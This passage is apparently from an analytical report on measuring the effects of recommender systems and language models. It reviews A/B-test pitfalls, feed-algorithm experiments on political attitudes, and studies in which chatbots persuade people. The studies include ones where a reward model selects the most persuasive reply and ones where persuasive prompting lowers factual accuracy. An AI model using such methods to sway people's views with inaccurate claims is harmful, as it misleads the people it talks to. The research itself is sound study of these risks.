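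A company can measure the combined effect of a year's changes by keeping a small random group of users on last year's recommender and comparing them with everyone else. It has to keep training the old model on new data during the test. Otherwise the old model will have no data on this year's songs and products, and the comparison will exaggerate the benefit of the new design.

### Conversions that would have happened anyway

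Ad platforms usually credit a purchase to an ad if the person buys within a set time after clicking or seeing it. These purchases are called attributed conversions, and some would have happened without the ad. Incremental conversions are those the ad caused.

Even a randomised test can credit a model with purchases that people would have made anyway. Suppose a company gives a new ad-ranking model to a random half of its users. If it counts every purchase in each half, whether or not the buyer saw an ad, then the new model caused any extra purchases in its half. But if it counts only purchases that follow an ad, the new model can score higher by showing ads for running shoes to people who already have a pair in their basket. Meta didn't specify in its remarks which kind of conversion rose by 15.7%.

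A rise in the conversions a platform attributes to ads could be much larger than the rise in conversions the ads cause. In the median Facebook campaign that Gordon and colleagues studied, ads raised purchases and other final steps by 5%, so they caused about five of every 105 conversions among people who saw them. If a platform attributed all 105 to the ads, a 15.7% rise would add about 16. For the ads to have caused all 16, their true effect would have to more than quadruple, from 5 conversions to 21. A good share of the 16 would probably have happened anyway, though some platforms now also train models to find people whose behaviour an ad will change.

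Some purchases also move from one advertiser to another. If a better recommender shows a runner one brand's shoes instead of another's, the first brand gains a sale and the second may lose one. A test that counts purchases from every advertiser on the platform will cancel out the gain and the loss, but it will miss a sale lost by a local shop that doesn't advertise there. The recommender has influenced which shoes the runner buys but not how many, so the first brand's gain shouldn't be counted as extra spending.

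### When the two halves of a test affect each other

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. On an ad platform the two groups share the same advertisers, and most advertisers have a fixed budget.

Suppose a shop spends $1,000 a day and pays $10 for each conversion, whichever model ranks its ads. Half the users get the old model and half get the new one. The new model bids more successfully in the platform's auctions and spends $600, which leaves $400 for the old model's half. In the test, the new model's half produces 60 conversions and the old model's half produces 40, an apparent gain of 50%. When the platform gives everyone the new model, the shop still has $1,000 to spend and gets 100 conversions, the same number as when everyone had the old model.

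Liu, Mao and Kang (2021), who worked at LinkedIn, propose dividing each advertiser's budget in two, so that ads shown to one test group can't use up the budget for the other (*Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*). In tests on two real marketplaces, they found that competition between the groups had biased ordinary A/B tests by as much as 230% of the true effect. Large platforms know about this problem, and some of Meta's tests may correct for it, but a reader of an earnings call can't tell which ones.

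Interference can also hide a gain. If both recommenders learn from the same data, the new one may recommend a video that gets many clicks, and the old one then learns from those clicks to recommend it too. This makes the old recommender look better than it would on its own and shrinks the measured difference between the two.

### Short tests and chosen results

People may react to a new recommender just because it is different, which is called a novelty effect. A feed that suddenly includes more cooking videos can hold someone's attention for a week, until cooking videos become familiar. A test that ends after that week would measure a gain that soon disappears. Newer recommenders may be more prone to this effect because they show much fresher content. Almost 45% of recommended Reels on Instagram were less than a day old in the third quarter of 2026, up more than 11 percentage points from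 the previous quarter.

People learn over time whether a platform's suggestions are worth looking at, so short tests can also miss effects that build slowly. *Focusing on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that Google users who saw many poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads, while those who saw better ones became more likely to click. A short test would have favoured showing more ads, because people took time to start ignoring them. Partly because of this research, Google halved the number of search ads it showed on mobile phones. A better recommender could similarly gain more influence over several months than its first test showed.

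Meta also chooses which results to announce. On an earnings call, executives have little reason to tell investors about a large model that added nothing. They can pick the app, period and measure that look best, and these change from quarter to quarter. In July 2026, for example, Li described an Indian clothing brand whose purchases rose by 13% after it adopted Meta's automated ad tools. That may well be accurate, but one brand out of millions is almost no evidence about the typical advertiser. The figures in the table are therefore more likely to describe Meta's better releases than its average ones. Even so, the 0.15% rise in sessions is strikingly small for what Li presented as the largest Reels ranking improvement Meta had ever shipped in one release.

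## Whether feed algorithms change political attitudes as well as use

Meta's figures for its recommender upgrades cover clicks, conversions and time spent, but not opinions. A feed that holds people's attention for longer might also change what they believe, or it might just show them more posts on non-political subjects such as football. The closest test is to switch some people from the usual feed, where an algorithm ranks posts largely by how likely each person is to engage with them, to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. If ranking for engagement changes opinions, the two groups should come to hold different views.

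### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested this around the 2020 American election. Their paper, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, covers about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From late September to late December, a random share of them got a chronological feed, and the rest kept the normal algorithm.

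People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a university news release. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. But the chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, how far apart they were on the issues, or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

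People given a chronological feed spent some of the time they saved on other ranked feeds. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people with a chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more, and that those with a chronological Instagram feed turned to TikTok. This may have weakened any effect of the chronological feed on their opinions.

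Related experiments from the same project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months reduced how much political news they saw and how often they clicked and reacted, but left polarisation unchanged. They also knew less about the news as a result, because most reshared political news came from trustworthy sources. Neither showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources nor removing political ads had a detectable effect on their attitudes.

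### Emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm while the experiment was running. Meta wanted people to see less news from untrustworthy sources after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. For part of the study, the control group's feed therefore contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

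Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time. If 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, the algorithmic figure would be 5.9%, and undoing a 24% cut would raise it to about 7.8%. On these assumptions, the emergency changes explain nearly half the gap, and the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the experiment began about six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

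Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

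The criticism damages the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes, but it still limits the second. The experiment found no sign that people's attitudes differed between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook used in the autumn of 2020. A comparison with the algorithm from an ordinary month might have given a different result.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether Meta had too much control over research of this kind. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the claim that companies controlled how researchers coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that researchers who rely on a platform's own classifiers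 produce results that others can't replicate.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

Guess and colleagues studied people who were already used to an algorithmic feed. If the algorithm had changed their views long before, or led them to follow particular accounts, three months without it might not have undone those effects. A better test would also include people who hadn't been using an algorithmic feed.

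*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, which was possible because X let users choose between the two kinds of feed. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them in its main text.

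| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | -0.06 (-0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
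| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

Switching on the feed algorithm made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. An effect of that size is a third of what Velez and colleagues found for a single open conversation with a chatbot, though the two studies covered different issues.

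Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches the results from Facebook and Instagram. The difference between the effects of switching it on and off is unlikely to be due to chance. The confidence interval for switching it off, calculated from the published P value, runs from about -0.03 to 0.06 SD on the combined measure, which easily excludes a reversal of 0.12 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because X's algorithm leads people to follow political activists, whose posts they keep seeing after they turn the algorithm off. The algorithm showed people more posts from activists and less than half as many from news outlets, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Among people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

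This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in attitudes. The comparison of follows covers only 556 people, and a difference of 3.7 percentage points seems too small to account for the whole asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated, and more of them used X to follow the news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may differ in other ways that the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see.

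### Reranking hostile posts

Both experiments compared feeds that the platforms already offered. Researchers can also build a ranking system around the attitude they want to study. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

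A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a random half of participants. In a second, it inserted extra polarising posts at random places. Participants used their normal feed for three days, then the altered feed for seven.

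An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the results for 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-100 scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval barely excludes zero, so either estimate could easily be too large. But the two experiments used different people, and both suggest that polarising posts make people feel colder towards the other party. Their average effect is about three standard errors from zero.

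Exposure to polarising posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second, yet the effects were about the same size. The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether a small increase in polarising posts matters as much as removing nearly all of them.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for longer and on more platforms. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Averaged over all five, the new feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The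 researchers found no significant effect on empathy, news knowledge or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

### Attention and persuasion

In these experiments, a feed's effect on attention did not reliably predict its effect on opinion. On Facebook and Instagram, the normal algorithm held people's attention much better than the chronological feed but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed attitudes without a detectable effect on engagement. Stray and colleagues' less polarising feeds reduced Facebook use by 22 seconds a day but increased X use by 19 seconds.

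One reason is that engagement can come from many kinds of content. X's algorithm showed people more politics than the chronological feed did, whereas the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram showed them less. If someone prefers cookery videos to arguments about immigration, a better recommender could show them more cookery, which could increase the time they spend on the feed and reduce its influence on their politics. Even on X, the largest increase was in entertainment, which rose from 42% of posts to 52%.

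People also engage with things they dislike. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that X's algorithm promotes posts at odds with users' values, possibly because users reply to argue with them. A recommender that counts angry replies as successes may get better at provoking them without persuading anyone.

Results also depend on which attitudes are measured. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about current news but not partisanship, which people rarely change within a few weeks. The length of the experiment probably matters less than one might expect, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week and Guess and colleagues found none after three months. The clearest difference between those two studies is what they changed in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts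 most likely to make people dislike the other party, while Guess and colleagues used a chronological feed, which changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out.

### No detectable change and no change

In Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw more polarising posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The data were too noisy for this difference to be statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on resharing.

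The result for polarisation in the X experiment is far more informative. Its P value implies a confidence interval of about -0.04 to 0.03 SD for the effect of switching the algorithm on, which rules out all but very small effects. The interval includes 0.027 SD, the effect that Stray and colleagues found, so the two studies can both be right, although only one reports an effect on polarisation.

The Facebook experiment had about 30 times as many people as Piccardi and colleagues' first experiment. If answers varied about as much in both, and the groups were of similar size, its standard error would have been less than a fifth as large. It would have clearly detected an effect of two degrees but could have missed one of a quarter of a degree. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that people's attitudes on things they care about are fairly stable, so briefly changing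 only one source of information often has no measurable effect. Years of exposure could still have a larger effect.

### What comparisons between users miss

An experiment of this kind can detect only effects that differ between its two groups. If an algorithm rewards outrage, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier posts, and people on both feeds will see them. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes the information available to everyone in this way. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarisation of a whole society, because people influence one another.

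Stray and colleagues expect their feeds to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, since people would have a reason to write more constructive posts. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much difference either would make. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. In the simulation, this reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of months. The result concerns engagement and doesn't show what would happen to opinions.

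None of these experiments compares a series of increasingly capable recommenders. A chronological feed makes no predictions, so it isn't an early version of an engagement algorithm. Even if it counted as a recommender with zero capability, comparing it with one algorithm would give only two points, which could not show whether influence rises in proportion to capability or levels off. Piccardi and colleagues' system predicted engagement no better than X's own. It changed attitudes because they designed it to move a particular kind of post within the feed.

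To find out whether better recommenders have more political influence, a platform would have to randomly assign people to older and newer versions with the same goal, then measure their opinions as well as the time they spend on the platform. The 2020 results don't cover Instagram's newer feed. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram switched to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, after Guess and colleagues had finished their experiment.

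## Controlled experiments that compare language models

Successive language models are easier to compare than successive recommender systems because researchers can ask each model to argue for the same position and measure how much each one changes people's views.

Anthropic published an early comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics that few people have firm views about, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. Among both small and large models, each generation raised support more than the one before. Claude 3 Opus, the largest and newest, raised it about as much as human writers did. The writers competed for a bonus but weren't experts in persuasion.

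Successive Claude models differed in size, training data and post-training, so the trend can't show which of these made them more persuasive. The rating scale was also coarse. Most participants either kept their first rating or raised it by one point, and Anthropic suspected that some were reluctant to move far from their first answer.

### Written messages and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, published in PNAS in 2025. They compared 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which they assumed had 300 billion each. They gave all the open models the same instruction training so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of post-training for the effects of size. The models wrote 720 messages on ten American policy issues. Each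 of the 25,982 American adults in the experiment read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

The average model's message moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points for each doubling in size and 2.9 for each tenfold increase. Returns therefore diminish with size, as they do with compute.

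The gain from size may have been even smaller among the largest models. The fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion. Yet neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Either the returns to size diminish faster among the best models, or the estimates for individual models were too noisy to show the gap.

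The researchers then examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored the messages for length, readability, moral language, emotional language and "task completion", which meant whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasiveness. The models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 on it were mostly small, and they persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected further increases in size to make written messages only slightly more persuasive.

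This explains well why a tiny model is unpersuasive, but it is weaker as a forecast. A score capped at 3 can't distinguish a competent essay from a brilliant one, so it would not measure any advantage larger models have beyond basic competence. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis before collecting the data.

The benefit of using a larger model differed between issues. Messages about veterans' healthcare had a large effect on people's views and improved more with model size, while messages about affirmative action had a smaller effect and improved less. The percentage gains could still be similar. For example, if doubling a model's size raises the effect from 10 to 11 points on one issue and from 5 to 5.5 points on another, persuasion rises by 10% on both.

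### Size, training and instructions in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered 19 models, 707 political positions and 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points with a 200-word message and by about 10.5 points in conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

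The researchers use an effect of 10.6 points as the baseline for current leading models. If each tenfold increase in compute kept adding 1.59 points, their pooled estimate, doubling that effect would take about 4.6 million times as much compute.

The pooled estimate combines two groups of models with different results. Among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.83 more points of opinion change (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was associated with only 0.32 more points (-1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3, for example, had about 12 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o but moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

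The experiments also tested several ways to make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The table compares each gain with the baseline effect.

| Change | Gain in points | Starting effect | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 | 52% |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 | 41% |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
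| A hundred times the compute (predicted) | 3.2 | 10.6 | 30% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the compute (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 | 5% |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the compute.

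Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that selected the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, which is a large model. Copying the method would also require tens of thousands of conversations, each with a record of how far it changed someone's mind. A simpler method, training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, had no significant effect.

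The reward model helped commercial chatbots much less. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which left less to choose between.

Giving the models personal information had even less effect. The researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons in the prompt, and trained the models on details such as age, education and political party. No version added more than one point. This may be because people reveal what matters to them during the conversation anyway, so a profile prepared in advance adds little.

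### Facts and accuracy

The chatbots received one of eight instructions at random. The most effective instruction, to present facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (beginning with a lot of listening) are popular with persuasion researchers, but both did worse than the plain instruction.

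The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation to test whether the facts themselves were responsible. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. This doesn't prove that the facts caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use evidence also changes a chatbot's tone, structure and length.

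Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. AI did most of the fact-checking, with humans checking a sample, and 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the August 2024 version.

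The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, however, the instruction that allowed the model to make things up was the most persuasive of four. But Anthropic compared invented evidence with other styles of argument, while the later experiment compared it with an instruction that already asked for plenty of facts.

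### Against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with five groups of human persuaders on ten British political issues. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives each human group's effect on opinion and the AI's lead over that group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
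|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

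The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and slowed its replies to about 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated gap of 0.0 points (-1.7 to 1.6). Participants rated the slower AI as more human, but they also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

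These limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points for each lost claim, compared with 0.3 in the 2025 experiments, where a typical conversation had about six claims. The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an additional claim persuades less when the conversation already contains many. The limits also removed more than four-fifths of the AI's words, estimated by multiplying average reply length by the number of turns, but less than a third of its effect.

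This experiment changed length, speed and the number of facts together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that people and AI are equally persuasive in ordinary life when they use the same number of words. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer, which may have slowed them down. A campaigner with a file of good answers could probably narrow the gap.

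In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 17 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

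The sums were tiny, and people were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, which is much easier than signing up to a monthly payment. The canvassing team had previously raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for the same charity, or about £36.50 each. More than four months after the experiment, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on donations. Participants also couldn't see or hear the canvassers. The experiment is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but it can't show whether the AI would raise more money than canvassers on a doorstep.

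### Whether newer models persuade better

The contest with experts also lets us compare older and newer models on the same issues. Judging by the dates of the follow-up survey, the first two studies took place around November 2025 and the third around April 2026. The first two must have used the older models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), while the third could have used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Adding the AI's lead to the human groups' effects gives an AI effect of about 12.9 points in the first study, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third, so the newer models were no more persuasive on average.

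This average could hide progress by individual companies, because a Grok model replaced a Gemini model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the two Claude models as the most persuasive, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The older Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above the newer GPT-5.4, which suggests that a model's developer matters more than its release date. A real gain of one or two points between the studies could also have gone unnoticed.

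*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a similar order. In an experiment with 12,988 Americans in August 2025, chatbots argued for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants and against a higher minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people who took its side.

| Persuader | For lower tuition fees | Against a higher minimum wage |
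|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The researchers took the human figure for the minimum wage from an earlier experiment and adjusted it to match the new participants. On both issues the average chatbot was clearly more persuasive than the video, but the differences between neighbouring chatbots are small enough to be due to chance.

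The ranking doesn't follow benchmark scores. Grok 4 had just scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, roughly double what OpenAI's o3 had scored earlier, but it was among the least persuasive models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google built to be fast and cheap, came second on both issues.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their best evidence is the contrast with the 2025 immigration experiment by some of the same researchers. In that experiment, Claude 3.5 raised support by about 13 points, about as much as a human video. In the new experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4 points, far more than the video used there. If the two experiments are comparable, the effect of a Claude conversation rose by about 70%.

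This is the strongest sign of a large improvement between generations, but the comparison is between separate experiments with different participants and instructions. The human video is a partial check. It seems to have had about the same effect in both experiments, so the second group probably wasn't just easier to persuade. The comparison can't show that general capability caused the increase, because Anthropic had also changed its post-training, and the new chatbots may simply have written more.

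A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so differences in results between the two experiments could come from the change in design as well as the newer models.

In the 2025 British study, the instruction that worked best told models to supply information. The August experiment used the same instruction, but across all four models it was no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and made little difference to Claude or Grok. Supplying more facts may help only if a model chooses good ones and presents them well, or these models may already have used plenty of facts without the instruction.

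Rankings from political conversations may not apply to other kinds of persuasion. Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote sponsored books. Claude Opus 4.5 was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.2 when there was no warning or labels, and 4 points behind when there were both. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Older work on persuasion in elections can't show much about progress since 2025. In a study published in Nature that year, Lin and colleagues tested 12 models in conversations about three elections. Chen and colleagues point out that the newest of these were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and that the study compared AI with human advertising only through estimates from earlier experiments. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang found that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. Current chatbots do better against people, but the systems, tasks and human opponents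 have all changed since then.

### Size as such, or what comes with it

One explanation of these results is that larger models are more persuasive because they know more, reason better and understand people better. The other is that instant writing, a large supply of facts and better post-training, which all come with progress in AI, account for most of the persuasive effect.

The first explanation has some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive, and the interval for the effect of size was well above zero. But the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest can barely hold a conversation. Much of the increase in persuasiveness may come from models becoming able to do the task at all, as seems to have happened with written messages. Current leading models have been able to do the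 task for a long time.

The second explanation fits the leading models better. Newer post-training increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness by more than the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase in compute. Grok-3 and Grok 4 were less persuasive than their size and benchmark scores would suggest. The AI's lead over the best debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Statistically adjusting for the number of factual claims also removed most of its lead over people.

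Speed and volume explain the gap between AI and people better than they explain differences between AI models. GPT-4o already wrote faster than anyone could read, so a newer model gains nothing by writing faster. A 294-word reply takes over a minute to read. Doubling its length would soon try readers' patience, and the later facts seem to add less. If volume is the main source of the AI's advantage, then the first fluent chatbots already had most of that advantage, and later models have to improve on it by choosing better facts.

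The two explanations overlap. A larger model may be more persuasive because it knows more facts, in which case adjusting for the number of facts hides part of the effect of size. Stronger models also seem better at following instructions to persuade. In the British study, the fact-based instruction helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o.

The 1.59-point estimate is also based only on compute used in initial training, which leaves out post-training, a large part of recent progress. If post-training counts as part of capability, persuasion should rise faster than the estimate based on initial training compute implies. The rise should also be less regular, because a company's next update could make its model less persuasive.

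### Room on the scale

Diminishing returns could also be an artifact of the survey's scale. Someone who starts at 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. Suppose a third of participants start at 95 and the rest have plenty of room. A model that would move everyone by 10 points if the scale allowed it would have a measured average effect of 8.3 points. For a model twice as persuasive, the measured effect would be 15 points, which is only 80% larger.

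In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues say this difference may partly reflect how little room the second group had to move further towards the position.

A ceiling on the scale probably doesn't explain most of the diminishing returns, though. They appear even among small models, whose effects are only a few points, nowhere near the top of the scale. A ceiling should also flatten the curve further among the best models, even when compute is plotted logarithmically. In both the 2024 and 2025 studies, the researchers tried curves that allowed for this extra flattening, but these curves predicted the results no better than a straight line. For their first set of conversations in 2025, they had also chosen issues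 with moderate support, so that most people would have room to move either way.

People who initially disagreed had the most room to change their minds, so they provide a more direct check on whether a lack of room hides improvements in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, instructions and training. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, 69% more than the 9.4 points for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, they moved opinion by 26.5 points, 74% more than the average of 15.2. If a lack of room had been hiding much of the improvement, the percentage gain should have been far larger in this group.

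Returns may instead diminish because some people won't change their minds whatever they hear. A finer scale would then still show diminishing returns. In the contest with experts, 48% of the people who began opposed to a position supported it after talking to the AI. A more persuasive model would have to win over the rest, who had already heard dozens of facts against their view and may be much harder to persuade.

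## Why tests of AI persuasiveness are noisy

Ten times the compute is supposed to make a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive, but few tests can reliably detect a difference that small. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, which had over 6,000 participants, the 95% interval for the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from about 9 to 29 points. Developers have the same problem, and less time to solve it, when they test whether their next model is more persuasive than their last.

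### What developers measure

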